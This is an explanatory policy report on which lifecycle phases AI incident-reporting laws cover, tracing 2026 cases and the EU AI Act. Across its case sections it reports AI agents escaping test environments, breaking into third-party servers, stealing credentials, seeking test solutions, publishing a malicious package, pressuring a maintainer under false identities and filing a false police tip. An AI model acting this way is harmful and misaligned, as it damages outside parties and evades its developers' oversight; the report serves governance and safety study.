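# Which phases of an AI system's life incident-reporting duties cover

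## What a reporting duty consists of, and the phases of an AI system's life

An incident-reporting duty is a legal obligation to notify a named authority of a defined event within a set time. Such duties are common in industries where failures can be fatal. In the United States, hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and medical device makers must report malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) collects these examples and draws lessons for AI from nine safety-critical industries.

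Duties for AI developers are newer. The European Union, California and New York have all enacted them, mainly to cover released products and harm that has already occurred. In July 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed that during internal testing its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Common Dreams, *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*). Whether a developer must report such an event depends on how the duty is worded, particularly on whether it applies before release.

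### The parts of a duty

A reporting duty specifies who must report, usually the developer or supplier of a product, and which events trigger a report. It may have a phase limit, which restricts it to events in certain stages of the system's life. It usually has a harm threshold, which is the kind and amount of damage an event must cause to require a report. The remaining parts are a deadline, a recipient, and the recipient's powers, which can include passing the information on, publishing it, auditing the company, or taking regulatory action.

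An event must be reported only if it meets all the conditions on actor, event, phase and harm. Even narrow exceptions can matter a good deal. Wei and Heim cite research on American data-breach laws, some of which exempted breaches of encrypted data. Companies in those states did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

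Reporting deadlines vary with severity. California's law, SB 53, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows between 2 and 15 days, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Companies can meet a short deadline if the first report only has to state what they know so far. For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim suggest a quick notice followed by an amended report after the investigation.

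The phase of an AI system's life gets little attention in the literature on designing incident-reporting systems. Wei and Heim describe these systems along seven dimensions: policy goal, who sends and receives reports, type of incident, how far the risk has materialised, whether reporting is compulsory, anonymity, and what happens after a report. Phase is not one of the seven, and Wei and Heim class incident reporting as a "post-deployment" measure.

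### What the reports are for

Authorities collect incident reports to warn others, to learn, and to hold someone accountable. Legislators will set the scope of the duty differently depending on which of these purposes they care about most.

One purpose of a reporting duty is to warn others. If an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) has found a way out of a widely used test environment, other developers who rely on that environment need to know within days, even if the agent did no damage and the model was months from release. This is a reason to set a short deadline and a low harm threshold, to cover every phase of the system's life, and to send reports to someone who can pass the news on.

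Learning is less urgent but needs many more cases. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. An authority that collects only harmful events therefore misses most of the evidence. But people who fear punishment keep quiet. The FAA therefore handed its Aviation Safety Reporting System to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes identifying details from the reports. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Only 23 of some 800 companies joined a railway scheme on the same model, also run by NASA, so the design does not guarantee participation.

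A narrower scope suits reporting meant for accountability. To impose penalties, a regulator needs a named company, a precise definition and, usually, actual damage, and mandatory reporting in other industries mostly covers severe harm. There is some evidence that such reporting works. Wei and Heim cite a finding that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly by deterring unsafe practices. They also note that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare, because the prospect of a fine discourages the candour needed for learning, and they suggest running separate systems.

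### Incident, hazard and near miss

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has proposed a common vocabulary. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

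- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. A hazard can also be a standing condition, such as a weakness in a system's design or training, that has not yet produced any event. A serious incident involves death, serious harm to health, or comparably grave damage of the other kinds.

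These definitions apply to every phase of a system's life. Perset and Aranda point out that development can cause harm before a system is broadly deployed, for example when training on proprietary material breaches copyright. They add that hazards may be present at any stage of the lifecycle. But the definitions are not binding, and the OECD leaves each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards to cover.

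Authors also define "incident" differently. Wei and Heim include near misses as well as events that cause harm, and use "hazard" only for the underlying condition. A law that required companies to report "incidents" without defining the term would cover near misses under Wei and Heim's definition but not under the OECD's.

The OECD has since turned its vocabulary into a reporting form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items for a report, seven of them mandatory. The severity field runs from hazard to disaster, so the form can record a near miss. No field records the phase of the system's life in which the incident happened. The closest is "breadth of deployment", where the smallest option is a pilot project, so a developer reporting a mishap in a training run would have to explain the circumstances in free text.

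In *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Raunak and Cihon (2026) separate attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. Their working definition of the second category covers development as well as use, but it still requires harm. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, federal guidance of October 2026 also covers the "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence), in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if no outside party suffers damage.

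### The phases of a frontier model

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) divides an AI system's life into planning, data collection, model building, testing, deployment, operation and retirement. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, a somewhat different list is more useful because it separates activities in which a model can act on the outside world from those in which it cannot.

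| Phase | What happens | Who is placed to notice a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The model learns to predict text and other data. It does not yet act through tools. | The developer's engineers; sometimes the owners of data that the developer used |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | The model attempts tasks with a browser, a command line or other software, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. | The developer, through its logs; the operator of any outside system that the model reaches |
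| Evaluation | The developer or an outside tester measures abilities and behaviour, at times with safeguards switched off. | The tester; the developer, if it has access to the records; the operator of any outside system |
| Internal use | Staff use the model for the company's own work, including research on the next model. | The developer and its employees, and rarely anyone else |
| Staged release | Selected customers receive the model first, then perhaps the public. | Customers, users, independent researchers and people whom the model harms, besides the developer |
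| Updates and repair (maintenance) | The developer changes the model, its safeguards or the software around it. | The developer, which knows what it changed; users, who see only the effects |
| Retirement | The developer withdraws access and archives or deletes the model and its data. | The developer, and whoever holds the remaining copies |

Pre-training and reinforcement learning are both training, and a law that uses the word "training" would normally cover both. In practice they differ because a model given tools during reinforcement learning can get into somebody else's computer. The Australian government's standard for retiring AI systems, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission*, warns of unauthorised access and data breaches at that stage too.

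The right-hand column matters for deciding who should have to report. Most duties name the developer, but the developer is not always the first to know. Hugging Face detected, contained and disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own models. Outside testers can also find out first. According to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the figure doesn't show how often released products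 misbehave. But the exercise does show that a tester, and even a volunteer who maintains a software project, can have evidence that the developer lacks.

Outsiders, by contrast, see almost nothing of internal use. Delaney and colleagues observe that models used internally often have access to training infrastructure, proprietary code and security controls, while outside testers and the public have little opportunity to scrutinise them. The authorities will probably hear of a failure only from the developer or from an employee who decides to speak up.

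The phases also overlap. The OECD's recommendation describes them as iterative and "not necessarily sequential". Anthropic had an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model available internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model publicly on 7 April. It then gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general commercial release. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. During such a period, an unreleased model may be writing code for the company while staff are still testing it. Developers also continue to evaluate models after release, and employees may use a version with weaker safety filters than the public one. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol together with a more capable prerelease model, both with reduced refusals for cyber tasks.

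A legislator can limit a reporting duty to certain phases by the model's status (whether the developer has ever released it) or by the activity in progress (whether it was a test). The choice matters if a released model escapes from an internal evaluation, because a rule based on status covers the event and a rule based on activity may not.

### Channels that are not reporting duties

Incident reporting is easily confused with other ways developers pass on safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes it from information sharing and incident response. It describes incident reporting as a formal, one-way notice to an authority after a qualifying event. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust. Incident response means containing an incident and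 recovering from it. The Forum's members, who include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, agreed in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

The Forum argues that near misses and precursors (milder events that share part of the causal path of a serious accident) should generally be reported through voluntary channels, because broad mandates would produce so many reports that important signals would be missed. The concern is reasonable given how common near misses are elsewhere, though the argument comes from companies that would have to file the reports. Wei and Heim are less categorical, writing that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary but could be mandatory if companies are not punished for what they report.

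Organisations can also report voluntarily to a government. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October guidance asks organisations to meet their legal duties and, beyond those, to voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has called incident reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays accounts by Anadolu Agency and Axios, notes that there was no word on how the government would monitor compliance or what sanctions it might apply. An official statement like the Force's does not by itself create a legal obligation. The governance index *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sensibly uses separate criteria for whether there is an official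 channel, whether there is a legal obligation, and whether near misses are covered.

Developers produce periodic risk reports on a schedule or when they have a new model, rather than in response to an event. Delaney and colleagues explain that the California and New York laws require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report on that risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends standalone reports at regular intervals over an extra section in the document that accompanies a model's release, since a model can be in internal use long before any release. Periodic reports can therefore cover internal use before release, which incident duties may miss. They provide poor warning, though, because an event early in a quarter can go unreported for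 nearly three months, and the developer has considerable discretion over what to include.

### One event, traced through a duty

Suppose a country's law requires a developer to notify the national AI office within 72 hours of learning that a model it has released has caused a death, a serious injury or at least $1 million in damage. The office may inspect and fine the developer.

A developer sends an unreleased model to an outside laboratory, which will test how well it finds software flaws. The laboratory has misconfigured its network, and on a Tuesday the model gets out through the gap, logs in to a parcel company's server with a leaked password and overloads it. Parcel tracking fails for forty minutes, which costs $20,000. The laboratory's staff find the traces on Thursday and tell the developer the following Monday.

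Under the OECD's definition this is an AI incident, though hardly a serious one, since financial loss counts as harm to property. Under the invented law nobody has to report it, because the model is unreleased and the phase limit excludes the event. If the legislature struck out the words "it has released", the event would still be exempt, because $20,000 is far below the harm threshold. If the legislature also lowered the threshold to $10,000, the developer would have to report by Thursday, nine days after the intrusion, because the 72 hours began only when the laboratory told the developer. If the laboratory had said nothing, the developer would have had nothing to report. The laboratory had the evidence from the start, but the law places no duty on testers.

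If the parcel company's server had rejected the password, the model's behavior and the gap in the network would have been the same, but there would have been no loss. No dollar threshold, however low, would cover that event, so the legislature would have to name near misses or control incidents in the law.

The recipient's powers also matter. The AI office can inspect and fine the developer, but the law does not provide for it to alert other laboratories with the same network setup. The developer could raise the matter through a voluntary sharing agreement or in its next quarterly risk report. Until it does, those laboratories may keep running tests with the same gap.

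## Incidents during training, evaluation and internal use in 2026

In a series of cases, AI agents that a company was training, testing or using internally entered or misused other people's systems. The break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented of these. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have each acknowledged at least one such case in 2026.

Four dates matter in each incident: when it happened, when someone detected it, when the affected party learned of it, and when the public did. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) treats the first three separately. The distinction matters because a reporting deadline that runs from detection can shorten only the time between detection and notice.

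### The Hugging Face breach

The tests measured how well two OpenAI models could find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is commercially available, and the other was a more capable research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards so that the results would reflect their full abilities, and it ran the tests in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. On 8 July the agents reached the internet anyway. OpenAI explains in a technical report of 26 August that the agents were trying to complete the test tasks and went to Hugging Face because it might hold relevant material, including solutions.

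Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. The agents also used resources belonging to two other outsiders: an account with a storage service that OpenAI does not name, and a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.

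Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had removed the attacker and informed law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose model the system used. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

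OpenAI discovered its agents' connection to the Hugging Face breach while investigating their attacks on its own research infrastructure. The agents were able to read 956 secrets stored there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An alert about these attacks reached staff on 19 July. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that its models were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

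The notice came nine days after the breach began, sooner than in most of the other cases, but by then Hugging Face had already dealt with the intrusion. OpenAI writes that the activity that triggered the alert played no part in the breach. Without that alert, the identification would probably have depended on Hugging Face, whose investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server.

In late May, about six weeks before the breach, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. They took it offline and made repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July, one day before the agents reached the internet again.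 OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Some of the earlier events happened in training, and not all of them stayed inside the company. On 13 May an agent in a training run used somebody else's Hugging Face credential to look for a file. On 26 May agents in another research project used such credentials to create a repository and a small web application on Hugging Face. Both episodes were minor compared with the July breach, and OpenAI has no evidence that the events of 26 May were connected to it. OpenAI described the episodes in its August report, 105 and 92 days after they happened. If it noticed them at the time, it could have warned Hugging Face in May that its agents were using other people's accounts.

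By 23 July OpenAI had stopped work with the research model and related models, and on 25 July it stopped training the research model. OpenAI published its account voluntarily. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains the dispute over whether any law required a report.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its test records on 23 July, and the company stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It published the first results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three incidents involved a test environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic had told the models that they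 had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from a company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. It continued after noting in its reasoning that the system was real. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed up for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

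The earliest of these events date from April, so Anthropic took roughly three to four months to find them. A follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar in the US House of Representatives dates the research model's incident to June. Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents. By 30 July it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. The letter also repeats an earlier question about whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular saw unusual network traffic before 23 July.

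According to SecurityWeek, the July search missed a batch of transcripts that Anthropic found in August while compiling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and was examining the incidents. The batch contained a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system during a cyber evaluation in January. Anthropic disclosed the case in September. This was the oldest of the four break-ins but the last to be found, six to eight months after it happened. Anthropic found it because an outside reviewer needed the records.

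Anthropic then widened the search to less serious behaviour and published more cases on 9 October. Its agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete and the department processed none, a spokesman said in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form but submitted the real one when the copy failed to load.

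Reports give conflicting dates for the applications. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, which draws on the Washington Post, gives one application in May 2026 and 19 in August 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts the 19 in August 2025. Hoefer's dates, "across May and August", fit the first version better. The White House has said that Anthropic discovered the cases in late September 2026. The company therefore took about 13 months to find most of the applications if PJ Media's dates are right, or one to two months if HuffPost Greece's are. HuffPost Greece's dates would also mean that Anthropic's agents were still filing forms with a government department after the July search had begun.

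Late on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it remembered someone matching "the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The tip went to spam and investigators never saw it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

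It is less clear which phase the tip belongs to. The police described an automated test. Anthropic said the model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. That could be an evaluation or a way of preparing training material.

One of the October cases came from internal use. While working for an Anthropic researcher, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the usual fee, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In evaluations, Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server, and Mythos 5 took paid data from a local government's property map. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all the October cases minimal, and the accounts of the police and the State Department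 don't contradict that.

### Cases at other companies and laboratories

On 18 June an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI had by then known about the breach for a month, and that it sent the notice to a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Fischer and Presta do not say whether the agent was in training, being tested or working for OpenAI's staff.

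Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. They do not say when the three companies learned of it, which matters more for limiting damage than when the public did. Axios reports that Meta has also acknowledged that one of its models hacked a real system during pre-release testing.

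Sometimes an organisation other than the developer discloses an incident first. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed unauthorised activity by a model in its own cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model as Mythos 5. Anthropic responded to that case and its own July findings by pausing outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

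Several more cases involve OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine describes a 4 September report that a swarm of agents had taken over a little-known German wiki and turned it into a message board. OpenAI confirmed within days that the agents were its own. OpenAI has also disclosed that its agents had unforeseen contact with the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. Transluce, an outside laboratory, recorded a failed attack on the Education Department's website by agents that were presumably OpenAI's. Neither account specifies the phase in which the incidents occurred.

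Two more OpenAI incidents occurred in phases that outsiders rarely see. During internal use, a model posted to the public part of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The other incident occurred during a training run on 20 September.

### How long the reports took

The table groups the main cases by phase. A dash means the accounts named above give no date. Delays are approximate where only the month is known.

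| Phase | Case | Event | Detected | Affected party told | Made public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI agent uses a stranger's Hugging Face credential | 13 May | – | – | OpenAI, 26 August | 105 days from event to publication |
| Training | OpenAI training-run incident | 20 September | – | – | – | – |
| Evaluation by the developer | OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | 9 days until OpenAI made the connection; notice the same day |
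| Evaluation by the developer | Claude files 20 visa applications | May and August (year of the August filings disputed) | Anthropic, late September | 8 or 9 October | Anthropic and the State Department, 9 October | For the 19 August filings, 1–2 months or about 13 months to detection; then 1–2 weeks to notice |
| Evaluation in an outside company's environment | Claude models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July (two of three reached by 30 July) | Anthropic, 30 July | 3–4 months to detection for the earliest; then 3 days to notice |
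| Evaluation | Claude Opus 4.6 breaches a third party | January | Anthropic, August | – | Anthropic, September | 6–8 months to detection |
| Evaluation by an outside tester | Gemini enters three companies | – | – | – | Google, after a press enquiry | Nearly 2 months before the public heard |
| Evaluation by an outside tester | Mythos 5 acts on the live internet | – | UK AI Security Institute | – | UK AI Security Institute, 4 August | – |
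| Internal test, phase uncertain | Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | 7 October | Police and Anthropic, 9 October | 72 days to detection; then 9 days to notice |
| Internal use | Mythos 5 queries a state database without paying | – | Anthropic | – | Anthropic, 9 October | – |
| Internal use | OpenAI model posts to public GitHub | – | – | – | – | – |
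| Phase not stated | OpenAI agent breaches Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, about 10 August | 10 September | By 23 September | About 53 days to detection; then a month to notice |
| Phase not stated | OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | – | – | – | A report of 4 September; OpenAI confirmed it | – |

Where both periods can be calculated, the time from incident to detection is usually much longer than the time from detection to notice. A deadline of 72 hours from detection would have saved six of the 81 days that the police in Philadelphia waited. It would have made no difference to the three organisations that Anthropic contacted on 27 July, except perhaps the one it could not reach. It would have helped most in Australia, where the government would have been told about four weeks sooner, though still some eight weeks after the breach. To shorten the time before detection,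 a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents as well as report incidents.

The phase in which an incident happened explains little of the variation in how soon affected organisations heard about it. Hugging Face heard within days because it was running its own detection and because OpenAI's agents had also set off one of the company's own alarms. Anthropic's incidents also happened during evaluation, but the organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

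### Counting the incidents

Published totals range from a handful to tens of thousands, mostly because some people count disclosures while others count incidents, test runs or single actions by an agent. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions in the July attack, which is one incident. Anthropic's three incidents of 30 July involved six test runs and one announcement.

Press reports of tens of thousands of cases do not necessarily conflict with an outside commentator's tally of about 30. The tally counts disclosures, and a single disclosure can cover many events, as Anthropic's 9 October disclosure did. The tens of thousands of cases are more likely to be runs or individual actions than separate break-ins. Neither number is a good guide to how often outsiders are harmed.

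The most useful counts come from those who hold the records, because they also report how many cases they searched. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports the total after the company extended its search. The four are the break-ins described above, and Anthropic found no others as serious. The count excludes the visa applications and the police tip, which Anthropic ranks as less severe.

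The UK AI Security Institute's rate of 10 runs in 122, about one in 12, is higher than Anthropic's, but the two are not directly comparable. The institute deliberately gave the model internet access, whereas many of the runs in Anthropic's total may never have encountered an open connection. The institute also counted any unauthorised activity, while Anthropic's six runs all ended in access to somebody's systems.

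These figures cover only incidents that somebody detected and chose to disclose, so they probably miss many. Before the summer, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Its first full search overlooked the January break-in, and the two victims it reached in July had not noticed the break-ins into their systems. If a developer discloses nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it had no incidents or never searched its records.

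Some of the apparent surge in incidents in the second half of 2026 comes from developers looking for them for the first time. All four of Anthropic's break-ins came to light after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, although one dated from January and others from April. The disclosure dates therefore do not show that agents began to misbehave more in that period.

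## When the duty begins under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. One concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The other concerns the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind the incidents of 2026. The high-risk duty explicitly depends on release. The European Commission disagrees with several outside experts about whether the duty for general-purpose models does too.

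### Who must report, to whom and by when

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems "placed on the Union market" to report serious incidents. A provider is a company that develops a system or model and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a system on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time. A developer that is still testing a high-risk system in its own laboratory therefore has no duty to report under Article 73.

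Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible remedies, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The provision doesn't limit this duty to any phase of a model's life, so any limit has to come from other parts of the Act.

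| | Article 73 | Article 55(1)(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems on the EU market | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Who receives the report | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | The Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline in the Act | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |
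| When it applies | In practice from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

The deadlines in Article 73 are maximums, counted in days from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate the incident, and it may not alter the system in a way that could interfere with finding the cause later until it has informed the authorities.

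Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a package of amendments known as the Omnibus entered into force and postponed the high-risk rules. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, those rules will now apply from December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment, and from August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Until those dates, Article 73 will have little practical effect.

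The duty for general-purpose models began to apply earlier, in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine providers until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 happened about three weeks before the Commission gained these powers.

### What counts as a serious incident

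Both duties use the definition in Article 3(49). A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes, as DLA Piper (2025) sets them out:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health;
- a grave disruption of critical infrastructure that cannot be reversed;
- a breach of duties in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
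- serious harm to property or the environment.

This threshold is based on harm, so it excludes near misses. If an agent escapes its test environment, enters someone else's server and leaves without doing damage, the event is a serious incident only if the intrusion itself infringed a fundamental-rights obligation, for example under data protection law. The Act does not define how much damage to property is "serious". The law firm DLA Piper reports that companies have criticised this and other vague terms because they make it hard to design a reporting process.

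Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, but it is unclear whether it has since adopted a final version. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, points out that the draft treats an indirect link between the system and the harm as enough. If a patient is harmed because a doctor relied on an AI system's misreading of a medical test, the system's provider has to report it even though the doctor made the decision. The draft is about high-risk systems, but the duty for general-purpose models uses the same definition, so the Commission would probably read "indirectly" the same way for them.

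The Commission has also published a separate reporting template for models with systemic risk. According to act legal, the template includes a statement that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That removes one reason for a company not to report a borderline case, though a report can still prompt an investigation.

### The exclusion for research and testing

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers are unsure what follows when a model escapes from a supposedly sealed test and affects real systems.

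The Act defines real-world testing as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. An escape from a test does not meet that definition, although one could argue that it turns the test into a real-world one, whatever the developer intended. The agents at Hugging Face, for example, ran code on production servers. Even a deliberate exercise on the live internet may not meet the definition. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was checking compliance with EU law when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police.

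Article 60 regulates real-world tests of high-risk systems in the listed fields. For example, a company needs an approved testing plan to try out an unreleased recruitment tool on actual applicants. If a serious incident occurs during the test, the company must report it to the national authority under Article 73, and must fix the problem or suspend the test. EU law thus already requires incident reporting for one kind of pre-release testing. This duty does not cover the events of 2026, because Article 60 applies only to high-risk systems and to tests that the developer planned to run in the real world.

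The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3(63), creates a further obstacle that has had less attention. It excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, with no exception for real-world testing. So even if an escape counted as a real-world test under Article 2(8), the developer could argue that the escaped model was not yet a "general-purpose AI model" and that Article 55 did not apply to it.

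### The argument for covering the whole lifecycle

The Commission takes a much wider view. It told Tech Policy Press that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", which it counts from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) contrasts this statement with the doubts of legal scholars. The Commission took the same position in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models.

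The Act gives some support to the view that a provider's duties begin before release. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce risks from the development of their models as well as from their sale and use, and a provider could hardly assess development risks if its duties began only at release. Under Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a provider should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Recital 97 exempts some models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. EU courts use recitals to interpret unclear provisions but do not let them override clear ones.

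The lifecycle argument works best for a model that the developer later releases. Once the model is on the market, the developer is its provider, and it is reasonable to ask what the developer did during training. The argument is weaker for a research model that never reaches customers, because the developer never becomes its provider. OpenAI has described the main model in the Hugging Face breach as a research model of this kind.

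Commission officials have offered two other arguments that could close this gap. They told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that they would decide case by case. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier argued that the Act applies "starting from the testing phase" if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market.

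These arguments would produce different duties. If internal use counts as market placement, a developer would have to report a serious incident in its own offices even if no agent left the company's network. Under Regnier's argument, the duty depends on where the effects occur, so a breach that affected only American companies might fall outside it. The wording of Article 2(8) does not obviously support either argument, since it refers to market placement and real-world testing and does not mention loss of control.

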